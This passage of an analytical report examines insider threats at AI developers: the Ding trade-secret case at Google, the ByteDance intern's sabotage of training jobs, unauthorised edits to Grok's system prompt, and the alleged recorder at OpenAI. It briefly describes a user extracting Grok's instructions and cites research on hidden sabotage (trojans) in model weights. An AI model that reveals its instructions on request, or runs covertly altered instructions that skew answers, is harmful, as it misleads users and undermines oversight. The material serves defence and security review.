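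An exchange with Rongshu's chairman suggests how Ding justified this to himself. When the chairman asked whether Google's internal library was confidential, Ding replied that the documents were, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. He was partly right, since engineers may take their general skills to a new employer, but he still worked at Google and had copied the documents.

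### Where Google's controls could have caught him

Google had many of the controls a reviewer would look for. According to the indictment, it logged file transfers, restricted sensitive documents to staff who needed them for their work, and trained everyone to protect its secrets. It also collected badge and login records in a database, which software and analysts searched for signs of malicious activity.

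| When | Control | What it recorded | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Monitoring of file transfers | The uploads, in logs, but without an effective alert | Nobody until 29 December 2023 |
| June 2022 to December 2023 | Ban on competing outside work, in the employment agreement | Nothing, because Ding disclosed neither company | Nobody |
| December 2023 | Duty to report remote work abroad, and automatic limits on network access from China | A laptop connection from China | Nobody flagged the location |
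| 2 December 2023 | Monitoring of file transfers | 66 files going to a second personal account | An investigator questioned Ding on 8 December and closed the case |
| 4, 6 and 8 December 2023 | Comparison of badge and login locations | Badge scans in California while Ding was in China | Nobody until 29 December |
| 26 December 2023 | Ordinary handling of a resignation | Notice to his manager, then attempts to open restricted documents | Security staff, but only after an outside tip |

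The problem in the first row is the hardest to fix. Google's software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, too many for anyone to read. Matt Linton of Google's security team testified that Ding's way of copying removed information that the software relied on to recognise company documents. An alert based on volume would not have needed that information. Sending 129 files to a personal account in one day is unusual for most engineers, whatever the files contain, though such a rule would also flag harmless uploads such as backups of family photographs.

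The second upload did set off an alert. Some of the 66 files contained information about Google employees, and security staff suspected that Ding might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, called him by video at 9 a.m. California time, which was 1 a.m. where Ding was. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that Ding looked dishevelled.

Ding said that he had saved the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and Fuller closed the case. This repeated Société Générale's mistake of relying on the person under suspicion to explain the problem and to confirm that it was fixed.

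The older uploads were already in Google's logs, and investigators found them three weeks later when they searched his history. Searching it on 8 December would have helped. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* dates his download of the stolen secrets onto his own computer to less than two weeks before he resigned, so it happened after Fuller's call.

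Google could also have noticed where Ding was. It had an alert, the "Impossible Location Signal", for when an employee's badge and login appeared in different places. Ding had asked an intern to scan his badge while he was away, and the laptop's internet address should have exposed this, but The Wire China reported that Google failed to flag the mismatch. Google's return-to-office rule had given otherwise honest employees a reason to falsify a security record. The intern testified that after the rule began, staff quite often scanned badges for each other.

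His resignation on 26 December contradicted what he had told Fuller 18 days earlier, which was itself a reason to reopen the case. Google did not act until someone, whose identity is not public, told it about the Beijing presentation.

Security staff suspended his network access within about an hour of the tip, but his laptop still worked. The next morning he entered the building with a guest badge and deleted thousands of files from the laptop before Google locked it. Google collected the laptop on 4 January 2024 and contacted the FBI the next day. Agents searched his home on 6 January, a day before his one-way flight to Beijing, and later found the files in his personal account.

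Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". That is too harsh for the days after the tip, when the company acted fairly quickly. It is easier to defend for the preceding 19 months, because Google would have had to tell any prosecutor who asked that it learned of the misconduct from an outsider.

### The verdict and the sentence

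On 29 January 2026, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts, seven of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage also requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. The Justice Department announced this as the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of the espionage counts on 20 August, less than seven months after the guilty verdict, but left the seven theft convictions in place. The espionage counts failed because the charged thefts ended in April 2023, while the evidence of Ding's interest in Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. By then, the judge wrote, Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

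On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison, minus one day, and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 to Google, as well as a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had lost nothing. They cited the judge's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product.

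Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the State Department imposed sanctions in October on Ding's business network of five Chinese entities.

The sentence is not unusually light. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who took files from Google's self-driving car project before going to Uber, was sentenced to 18 months in prison in 2020. The judge called the theft the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen. According to the US Department of Justice, Levandowski admitted causing a loss of up to $1.5 million. President Trump pardoned him in 2021. Developers therefore can't rely on the courts to make up for thefts that their controls miss.

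### The reasonable-measures rule

An employee who copies a company's confidential information may escape conviction if the company's controls are weak. Under federal law, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. The same definition applies when the company sues under that law. If a court finds the measures inadequate, copying the information is not trade secret theft, however dishonestly the employee behaved. The company may still sue for breach of contract, but an engineer seldom has enough money to cover the loss.

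Reasonable measures need not be perfect. In 1970 a federal appeals court, applying Texas law, held that the chemical company DuPont did not have to put a roof over a half-built plant to stop someone from photographing it from an aircraft. Judges and juries generally ask whether the precautions made sense given the value of the secret and the cost of protecting it.

Ding's lawyers based much of their case on this rule. They argued that more than 160,000 people at Google could open many of the 105 documents, that some carried no confidentiality notice, and that Google's patents already disclosed part of the contents. They also criticized the confidentiality labels. One item marked confidential was a cartoon, and Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quotes the lawyer Grant Fondo as telling jurors, "No one seemed to know what the system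 was."

The figure of 160,000 is hard to reconcile with the indictment's statement that Google limited access to the secrets to staff whose duties related to them. Both may be partly right if Google restricted some design documents and left others open to most of the company. The jury heard little independent evidence about this access. Chhabria let the defence's expert describe good practice in general but barred testimony about Google's own practices, as MLex's *US partially wins bid to bar IP expert testimony* (2025) reports.

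Jurors had to mark each document they considered a stolen trade secret. According to a defence motion quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026), they found that the government had failed to prove 97 of 112 alleged secrets. Other accounts give the total as 105. The remaining 15 were enough to convict Ding on every theft count. A document could fall short on secrecy, protection or value, so the result doesn't prove that the jury thought Google's controls were poor.

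The main danger for an AI developer is sharing information too widely inside the company. Engineers work faster when everyone can read research notes, but each extra reader makes it harder to argue later that the notes were secret. Labelling everything confidential doesn't solve the problem, because staff can't use the label to identify sensitive documents if it also appears on cartoons.

The rule is harsher than the French approach in one respect, because inadequate measures can remove trade secret protection entirely, whereas Société Générale's faults only reduced what Kerviel owed. The rule is also easier to satisfy than the test for compliance programs, under which the Justice Department would ask a company under investigation for evidence that its measures worked. The indictment lists Google's guards, cameras, agreements and training as proof of reasonable measures but does not cover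 how well any of them worked.

### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had resigned the month before to join its competitor OpenAI. xAI accused him of copying confidential material about Grok to a personal system three days before he resigned, after selling about $7 million of xAI shares. It also alleged that he renamed files and deleted logs to hide the copying, and later admitted in a handwritten statement that he had taken material. In early September a federal judge temporarily barred him from generative AI work at OpenAI.

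xAI's account is of a short theft by someone on the way out. The company said that it found the copying in a review of its security logs, within weeks, where Google took 19 months and needed a tip. Li had still gone by then, so even a fairly prompt review left xAI asking a court to limit what a competitor might learn.

### Checks on outside work and departing staff

California law voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so neither Google nor xAI could forbid the move. Employers there can generally prohibit competing work during employment, as Google did, but a clause signed on joining depends on the employee to report a breach. If staff had to declare outside work every year, anyone hiding it would at least have to lie explicitly. The company could then check the declarations of people with sensitive access against company registers and public announcements. MiraclePlus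 published Ding's biography, which mentioned his work at Google, the day after his presentation. The company should run these checks on everyone with the same level of access, whatever their nationality, because singling out Chinese-born engineers would be unlawful discrimination and would have missed Levandowski.

When an employee gives notice, security staff should review that person's past file transfers before the last day. A 30-day review would have covered the copying that xAI alleges but missed Ding's main uploads, which ended almost eight months before he resigned. For people who handle valuable secrets, the review should go back as far as the logs do and include any earlier case that was closed on the employee's word.

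The company should also limit the person's access to what the handover requires. If it suspects theft, it should disable the account, badge and laptop at the same time and collect the laptop that day. Google did these things separately, which gave Ding time to delete files. Someone planning a theft can still finish copying before giving notice, so exit checks can't replace monitoring during employment.

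## ByteDance and xAI: staff who altered models without permission

Ding copied Google's files without altering the originals, but insiders can also damage a company's own systems. In 2024, Tian Keyu, an intern at TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance, interfered with the company's model training. At xAI, unauthorised edits to the Grok chatbot's standing instructions in February and May 2025 changed what it told the public.

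### What ByteDance confirmed

Tian, a graduate student, had interned at ByteDance since 2021. The company dismissed him in August 2024, and the public heard about it in October, when people posted on Chinese social media that an intern had planted malicious code in the company's training system. Fortune (2024) reported that the posts put the damage at up to $10 million.

ByteDance confirmed that an intern had maliciously disrupted a research project's training jobs. It said online claims of more than 8,000 affected graphics cards and losses above $10 million were seriously exaggerated (凤凰网科技, *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？*, 2026). The company also said its official projects and other business were unaffected (TechNode, 2024).

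According to an internal notice of 5 November 2024, the intern wrote and altered code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated its resources, and this wasted computing resources. ByteDance also informed his university and two industry anti-fraud associations.

### Ten days or four months

On a podcast in October 2026, Tian said that another intern had been taking colleagues' computing power and shutting down their programs, and that complaints to the team leader had changed nothing. He said he then stopped that intern's programs himself, about five times in roughly ten days. According to 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), he called this answering violence with violence and said it was wrong. He added that the other intern had administrator rights and could act more openly.

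Former colleagues responded with a document that three of them backed by name. They say the interference lasted four months and affected two projects, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除的实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). One was a research project with no more than 100 graphics cards, and the other was Goku, a video-generation project to which ByteDance began moving resources in April 2024. Engineers spent much of May to July rerunning jobs and checking hardware, data and settings, and the colleagues say Tian took part in the meetings about the faults.

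The search ended on 30 July, when a team member happened to find altered code on one machine. The machine's login records showed that only Tian and its owner had used it. The next day the team found more suspicious code in Tian's own folder.

The colleagues' account is more detailed than Tian's, but they are the injured side, and neither he nor ByteDance had responded to it when it was published. Tian has reason to play the matter down, since investors had just put nearly $30 million into his new company. A complete record of who changed which file, and when, would show whether the interference lasted ten days or four months, which login records for a single machine can't do.

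Someone eventually checked those records and identified a suspect within a day. Nobody had looked earlier because failed training jobs usually have innocent causes. A team with months of unexplained faults should therefore check who has been changing its code, in addition to checking its hardware. Once sabotage is a possibility, people from outside the team should do the checking, because the person responsible may be attending the team's meetings.

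If Tian is right about the ignored complaints, dismissing him fixed only part of the problem. ByteDance would also need to ask why an intern could shut down other people's work and why the team leader let it continue.

### The court's award

ByteDance at first left the matter to Tian's university instead of suing, according to company insiders quoted in 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026). But they said he kept denying responsibility, blamed other interns and complained to the police about rumours. In November 2024 a Beijing court accepted the company's claim for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) called such a large claim against an intern unusual.

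The court rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology, but ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that Tian also forfeits his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of pay plus some legal costs, so it may already include the forfeited wages.

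Another Beijing court case from 2024 ended far more harshly. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes an engineer named Wang, whose employer had moved his department to new servers. The company told staff they no longer had permission to use the old ones, and everyone acknowledged the message, but Wang's old login still worked. He used it to start deleting another department's files and went home. The deletion ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff stopped it, and it affected about 89 terabytes of models and data.

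Wang received five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer system, and a higher court dismissed his appeal in June 2026. His penalty isn't directly comparable to Tian's because Wang's case was criminal and Tian's was civil. Missing files and a halted department are also much easier to prove than the cost of training jobs that fail now and then. Wang's employer could have prevented the damage by disabling the old logins on the day it announced the change.

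### Two changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers questions on X (formerly Twitter). Like other chatbots, it follows instructions in a system prompt. In February 2025, a user asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print its instructions. These included "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk owned xAI, and Trump was the US president.

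xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes him as saying that this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. According to eWeek, he also said that the employee had seen negative posts and wanted to help, and that code reviewers had missed the change.

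In the early hours of 14 May, someone changed Grok's prompt again. For several hours, Grok responded to unrelated questions by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a discredited claim about the organised killing of white people. According to IT-Online, xAI said that an unauthorised modification had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", in breach of the company's policies and values. xAI did not name the person responsible.

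xAI then promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review. It also promised a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI already had a review process in May and that whoever made the edit got around it.

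### What February should have taught xAI

Under the prosecutors' test, a company should learn from earlier warnings, and xAI received one almost three months before the May incident. Its promises after that second incident were aimed at weaknesses already visible in the first.

| Weakness visible in February | Promise in May | How xAI could test it |
|---|---|---|
| An employee changed the live prompt without asking anyone | No changes without review | Have a trusted employee try to push a harmless change without approval |
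| Reviewers missed the change | Additional checks | Submit a few bad edits and count how many reviewers catch |
| Users noticed before the company did | Round-the-clock monitoring | Plant an odd answer and time the response |
| Users had to get the prompt out of Grok itself | Published prompts | Compare the published text with the prompt in use |

Babuschkin's explanation in February was about the employee's background and good intentions. A root cause analysis would have examined why the company's systems let the edit through. He said that the employee asked nobody and that reviewers missed the change, so it is unclear whether a reviewer approved the edit without reading it properly or never saw it. Fixing the first fault would require better reviewers, while fixing the second would require software that blocks unreviewed changes.

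He also said that "the system is working as it should", because open prompts had let users find the problem. The open prompts did help, but prosecutors give credit to companies that discover misconduct themselves. Customers had already seen the altered answers before anyone complained.

xAI may have tightened its review between the two incidents. It didn't explain how someone was able to change the prompt in May or why nobody noticed at first, as heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out. Without that explanation, outsiders can't judge whether another layer of review would have stopped the edit.

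The public can follow only one of these controls over time, the published prompts, and even a regularly updated page doesn't prove that Grok runs on the same text. To show that it maintained the other controls through 2026, xAI would have to produce records of the approval for each prompt change, the monitoring team's staffing and alerts, and the results of tests like those in the table.

### Review before release

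An edited prompt affects the next user who asks a question, whereas a stolen file harms the company only when someone uses it. The edit may be a single sentence, so an alert for unusually large transfers won't catch it. Fast detection helps more against prompt edits than against weight theft, because a company can restore an old prompt in minutes, but the best protection is to stop the edit before release.

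In an effective review, the author submits a change to the prompt, and the software shows which words differ from the current version. Automated tests run the same few hundred questions, including some about politics and the company's owner, through the model with the old and new prompts. A second person, whom the author did not choose, reads the differences in wording and answers. The deployment system then accepts only the exact text that this person approved. In an emergency, staff may need to deploy a change before it is reviewed, but someone should review it within hours.

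The deployment system matters most because administrators who can edit the live prompt directly can bypass the review rule. The company should block direct edits, or at least send an alert whenever the running prompt differs from the approved one.

Research teams change experimental code throughout the day, so they can't get two-person approval for every change, and isolation suits them better. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden sabotage of models, cites ByteDance as evidence that even junior insiders could substantially threaten AI models. It describes an Apple system that frequently rebuilds its computing environments, which wipes out unauthorised changes. A lab that did the same would start each training job from an approved copy of the code and need two-person approval only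 for changes to that copy.

Sabotage of a model's weights is harder to undo than a bad prompt. Reese and colleagues found that statistical checks of the weights became much less effective on large, complex models, and that nobody can yet remove a hidden behaviour and be sure the model is clean. A developer would probably have to retrain from a version saved before the sabotage, which requires knowing when the sabotage began.

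### Records that staff can't quietly rewrite

An ordinary log can help to establish the date, but an administrator may be able to edit it. In its suit over copied secrets, xAI accused Xuechen Li of deleting logs. A tamper-evident log makes such edits visible. For each entry, software computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one letter of the text. It computes each new hash from the new entry and the previous hash together:

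hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

H is the function that produces the hash. If someone changes entry 40, its hash and every later hash no longer match. A saboteur who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the engineering team, such as its auditor. The recomputed hashes would then differ from the auditor's copy.

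Each entry should record the account, the time, the text before and after the change, and the approver. For a trained model, the entry should also identify the code and data used to produce it. With such a record, ByteDance could have checked another allegation by Tian's colleagues, that a model he presented as his project's work was really one that anyone could download.

Hashes protect only what the log contains. They don't correct a false entry or reveal a change made through an unlogged route. An account name also doesn't prove who used the account, so investigators may still need badge records or messages to identify the person.

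### A rogue employee or a manager's wish

A company can blame a rogue employee for a decision that its managers wanted. It is reasonable to suspect this in the February case, because the change protected xAI's owner from criticism. Futurism's *Get Grokked* called the situation "credulity-straining". Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes long-standing questions about whether Musk or his lieutenants had meddled with Grok's answers for political reasons, but also reports that Grok often contradicted Musk's opinions, including on immigration. Those contradictions make constant political control unlikely, but managers could still have asked for one particular change.

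The change record would show who wrote and approved the edit. Messages from the preceding days might show whether a manager asked for it. It would also help to know when managers first learned of the edit, and whether they ordered its removal before or after users complained publicly. If they knew for days and acted only after the complaints, the rogue-employee explanation would be hard to believe. An investigator who doesn't report to those managers should collect this evidence, since xAI's executives can't credibly clear themselves.

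Concealment matters too, as it did in Kerviel's case. Someone who evades review in the early hours seems more likely to be acting against the company than for it. Evasion is weaker evidence at xAI, because a senior person might also bypass review to keep an order secret.

There may also have been no order. Babuschkin described the February employee as someone who saw criticism and guessed what would help. Sales goals had a similar effect at Wells Fargo. If staff at an AI developer believe their owner will welcome a flattering edit, some will make one without asking. Investigators could look for earlier edits of the same kind and check whether managers praised or punished the people who made them.

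A reliable record also protects employees from false blame. If a manager orders a change and later denies it, the employee can point to the recorded approval. Insiders at ByteDance said that Tian had blamed other interns, and the login records gave those interns some protection.

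## OpenAI: the recording device in the executive meeting room

Better records of code and prompt changes would have settled most of the open questions at ByteDance and xAI, but they are little help against an insider who eavesdrops. Federal prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, of hiding an audio recorder in an executive meeting room at the company's San Francisco offices in September 2026. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has decided whether he did it. OpenAI has confirmed that it found a recorder, told the FBI and dismissed an employee. Most of the other details come from prosecutors.

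### From the first recorder to the arrest

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI in July 2025. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* describes him as a product team engineer. During a security sweep on 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of the meeting room's television. Its contents were encrypted. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, and Alfozan was not authorized to enter it.

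The room had no camera when the recording device was placed there. OpenAI added one afterwards, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026). The table lists the main events and, separately, the evidence that prosecutors or OpenAI have described for them.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| September | Alfozan was near the room on nearly a dozen occasions | Cameras elsewhere in the office |
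| About 28 September | Someone installed the recorder | OpenAI's own analysis; no footage from inside the room |
| 30 September | OpenAI found the recorder | OpenAI's confirmation |
| 5 October | Alfozan entered the room and looked behind the television | The new camera |
| 5 October | OpenAI staff found a second, similar recorder | It was in an unattended bag with his wallet and identification |
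| 9 October | The FBI arrested Alfozan | Court record |

Both KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* and Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) describe the 5 October footage as showing the accused engineer planting the device. That can't be true of the first recorder, which OpenAI had found five days earlier. The footage is still damaging, since few people have a reason to look behind a meeting room's television, but it doesn't show who put the recorder there. The second recorder seems like stronger evidence because it was with his wallet.

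Prosecutors also say Alfozan used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a recorder. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, the questions covered continuous and speech-triggered recording, listening live through a browser, and encrypting the memory card.

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations. Because the charge covers attempts, they don't have to prove that the recorder captured anything or that he gave a recording to anyone. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or with acting as a foreign agent, a charge they brought against Twitter's Abouammo.

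OpenAI seems to have responded well after the discovery. It watched the room and went to the FBI, whereas Twitter confronted Alzabarah, who left the country the next morning. According to prosecutors, Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, three days after his arrest. A company that waits like this leaves a suspect at work, so it should quietly remove that person's access to the most sensitive systems.

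### OpenAI's statement and the November filings

On 13 October OpenAI said it had "no indications" at that time that the employee had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. It also said it had evidence that he planned to place more recorders around the building.

In November prosecutors described a larger loss. They said that Alfozan's own computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of discussions at OpenAI throughout September, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026). Many of these involved what "may be trade secrets". Focal News reports that foreign government representatives took part in at least one of the meetings, and that Alfozan had AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content. Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly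 affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that prosecutors also accuse him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential files.

These allegations don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's statement. Neither a recording of executives talking nor a photograph of a strategy document is source code. But the statement covered only three kinds of information, and a reader in October could easily have concluded that nothing valuable had left the company. An hour-long recording of senior researchers explaining which training methods failed might help a competitor more than a folder of code would.

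The statement also depended on what OpenAI could see. Its logs can record that an employee opened a document, but the entry is the same whether they read it or photographed the screen. The logs can't record what was on a personal computer, which investigators had to search. After an incident like this, a company should list both the systems it has checked and what it has not yet been able to check, including conversations, photographs and paper.

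### The Saudi contacts and the bond decision

Prosecutors say that Alfozan exchanged WhatsApp messages about AI projects with a member of the Saudi royal family and officials from the kingdom's communications ministry. In May 2026 the royal wrote, "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!" and Alfozan answered "100", according to Focal News. Reuters reported that the royal also tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026).

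An engineer can discuss a job with a foreign government without spying for it. The contacts would matter much more if prosecutors could match a Saudi official's request to a particular recording, as they matched Binasaker's requests to Abouammo's lookups, but they do not appear to have described such a match.

The contacts mattered most in the argument over bail. On 19 October Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail because of a "significant" risk that he would not return to court (Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover a bond of any amount, which Tse compared to a blank check. Alfozan's wife and infant son had already left for Saudi Arabia in business class, and prosecutors allege that a Saudi military official bought their tickets (CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in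 office*).

The defence asked again in November. Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that his client was stealing trade secrets, or to support "speculation" that he was an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that Rizk was assuming, without support, that their investigation was over. The admission Rizk describes is hard to reconcile with dozens of recordings that may contain trade secrets. Investigators may have found or reviewed the recordings after prosecutors made the admission, or they may have no evidence that Alfozan meant to pass the recordings on.

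Judge Tse agreed to release Alfozan on 24 November, saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." Alfozan had to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. He was to pay $500,000 of his $1 million bond, and three long-term friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

Tse was deciding whether Alfozan would return for trial. His remark was about spying for a government, which prosecutors have not charged, and it doesn't establish who hid the recorder. Some headlines nonetheless presented the decision as doubt about the whole case.

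On 25 November prosecutors asked the court to revoke Alfozan's release, arguing that he had as much reason to flee as when Tse first ordered him held. Rizk says his client has complied with every condition and will not flee. The court scheduled a hearing for 3 December, and there appears to be no public report of the outcome yet.

### Sweeping a room for recorders

A security sweep is a search of a room for hidden microphones, cameras and transmitters. Searchers look behind furniture and inside fittings, compare the room with photographs or an inventory of what should be there, and scan for radio signals. The scan can find a device that transmits, but a recorder that only saves sound to a memory card may not give off a signal the scan can detect. To find that kind of recorder, searchers need to look by hand or use a detector that picks up electronic components even when they are switched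 off.

Someone has to come back for a recorder that has no transmitter, so a camera in the room can help even if a sweep misses the device. OpenAI had cameras in the surrounding office but none in a room where executives discussed some of its most valuable information. A camera without a microphone, aimed at the door or the television, would record who went in without creating a second recording of the meeting. It could also have shown who installed the first recorder, which prosecutors must now prove from other evidence.

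How often a company sweeps matters as much as how well. Suppose it sweeps a room every *T* days, each sweep finds a hidden recorder with probability *p*, and an insider who doesn't know the schedule plants one. On average, the recorder stays in place for

*T* × (1/*p* − 1/2) days.

If weekly sweeps never miss, a recorder is found an average of 3.5 days after it is planted. If each sweep finds the recorder only half the time, the average rises to 10.5 days. An insider who knows the schedule can remove the recorder before each sweep and put it back afterwards, so the company should vary the timing and keep sweeps off shared calendars. For a few very sensitive meetings, it can sweep the room just beforehand and lock it until everyone arrives.

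OpenAI's sweep looks excellent by this measure, because it found the recorder about two days after someone installed it. But prosecutors allege in the November filings that Alfozan recorded meetings throughout September without attending them. If he did, the recorder installed on about 28 September can't account for most of the recordings. He would have needed another device, another room or an earlier installation, and OpenAI would have missed weeks of recording before it caught the last two days. OpenAI should compare the date and place of each recording with its sweep records to find out whether its sweeps worked.

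Access to the room was another weakness. Alfozan was not authorized to enter, but the cameras repeatedly showed him near it, and he walked in on 5 October. OpenAI may have left the room open that day to see who came back. But if the door was normally unlocked, the restriction was as weak as Twitter's written ban on needless lookups. A badge reader on the door would have enforced the restriction and recorded each entry. It would have been cheaper still to cover or disable the television's USB ports, which can power a hidden recorder for as long as the television supplies them with power.

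### Internal AI search as a risk and as evidence

Prosecutors allege that, before 28 September, Alfozan used an internal productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's building addresses, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026)). According to the Reuters report, a court filing also accuses him of using a staff AI tool to search for documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. He allegedly asked which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

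Many companies rely on obscurity without intending to. An employee may have permission to open a huge number of documents but not know which ones matter. Suppose a company's shared drive holds 50,000 documents and each takes two minutes to skim. Skimming them all would take about 1,670 hours, or ten months of full-time work. Few people would try, which hides the fact that the permission is far too broad.

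An AI search tool removes most of that work. It typically breaks the company's documents into short passages and stores a numerical summary of each passage's meaning. When an employee asks a question, the tool finds the passages closest in meaning, and a language model writes an answer from them. The employee doesn't need to know a file's name, the project's code word or which team wrote the file.

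The tool can also work out things that nobody wrote down. Suppose a calendar shows that an executive will be in Riyadh, a briefing note lists the subjects of a meeting, and an organisation chart shows who handles those subjects. Each document might be harmless enough to share with the whole company, but together they suggest who will meet a minister, which is what Alfozan allegedly wanted to know. A company that reviews its documents one at a time will miss this risk.

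Most such tools can check the user's permissions and leave out documents the user can't open. The company needs to turn this check on, because a tool that searches with its own, wider permissions could reveal almost anything. But the check can't fix permissions that were already too broad. A company should reduce them before it introduces the tool, and then have testers with ordinary accounts try to extract executives' travel plans or the details of an unreleased model. The testers should judge both the answers and the documents the tool used to produce them.

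AI also makes stolen material easier to use. Someone who secretly recorded hundreds of hours of meetings used to have to listen to them to find what they wanted. Prosecutors describe transcripts sorted by date and content, which would let a person search the conversations in seconds.

The same tool can give investigators unusually good evidence. A file log shows that someone opened a calendar but not why. A question in plain language often reveals what the person wanted, and a series of questions reveals more. Asking for a room's capacity or checking a calendar is ordinary. But it would be hard to explain why an engineer with no part in government meetings asked about both, and then about who will meet Saudi ministers.

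That pattern is much easier to see after an arrest than before one. Nothing public suggests that Alfozan's questions set off an alert when he allegedly asked them. An alert for every question about meeting rooms would give reviewers too many to check, so the software would have to consider a person's questions alongside their job and, ideally, badge and camera records. It would still flag innocent people, such as an assistant planning an executive's trip.

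Staff also use these tools to ask about pay, illness or how to report wrongdoing, and they may stop asking if managers can browse the logged questions. At OpenAI, such a worry would add to the one raised by the disputed dismissals of three safety researchers in October 2026. Only a small investigation team should be able to read the log, and its members should have to record a reason for each search.

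OpenAI probably could not see the chatbot questions about building a recorder, since they allegedly came from his wife's account. An insider who knows the company logs its own tools will use something else for the most incriminating questions. But only OpenAI's own tools could search its internal documents, so some evidence was likely to end up in its logs. OpenAI says it also used its models to analyse the recorder and identify who had planted it.

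### The earlier warnings from staff

The Reuters investigation, published in early November, draws on five people familiar with OpenAI's security practices. They said employees had raised concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, including with senior leaders and the board. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors such as Google and Anthropic. These employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive technical information fairly easily.

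Their main concern was how much each employee could read. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository (a monorepo), and anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects unrelated to their work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it, and an agent that reads code all night weakens that protection more than a tool that answers one question at a time.

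OpenAI disputes part of this account, saying that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls and that the monorepo excludes its model weights and some of its code. OpenAI and one of the five people said that the company has since restricted access to sensitive research. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said that OpenAI invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and governments, and that its recent actions show its security program "doing its job".

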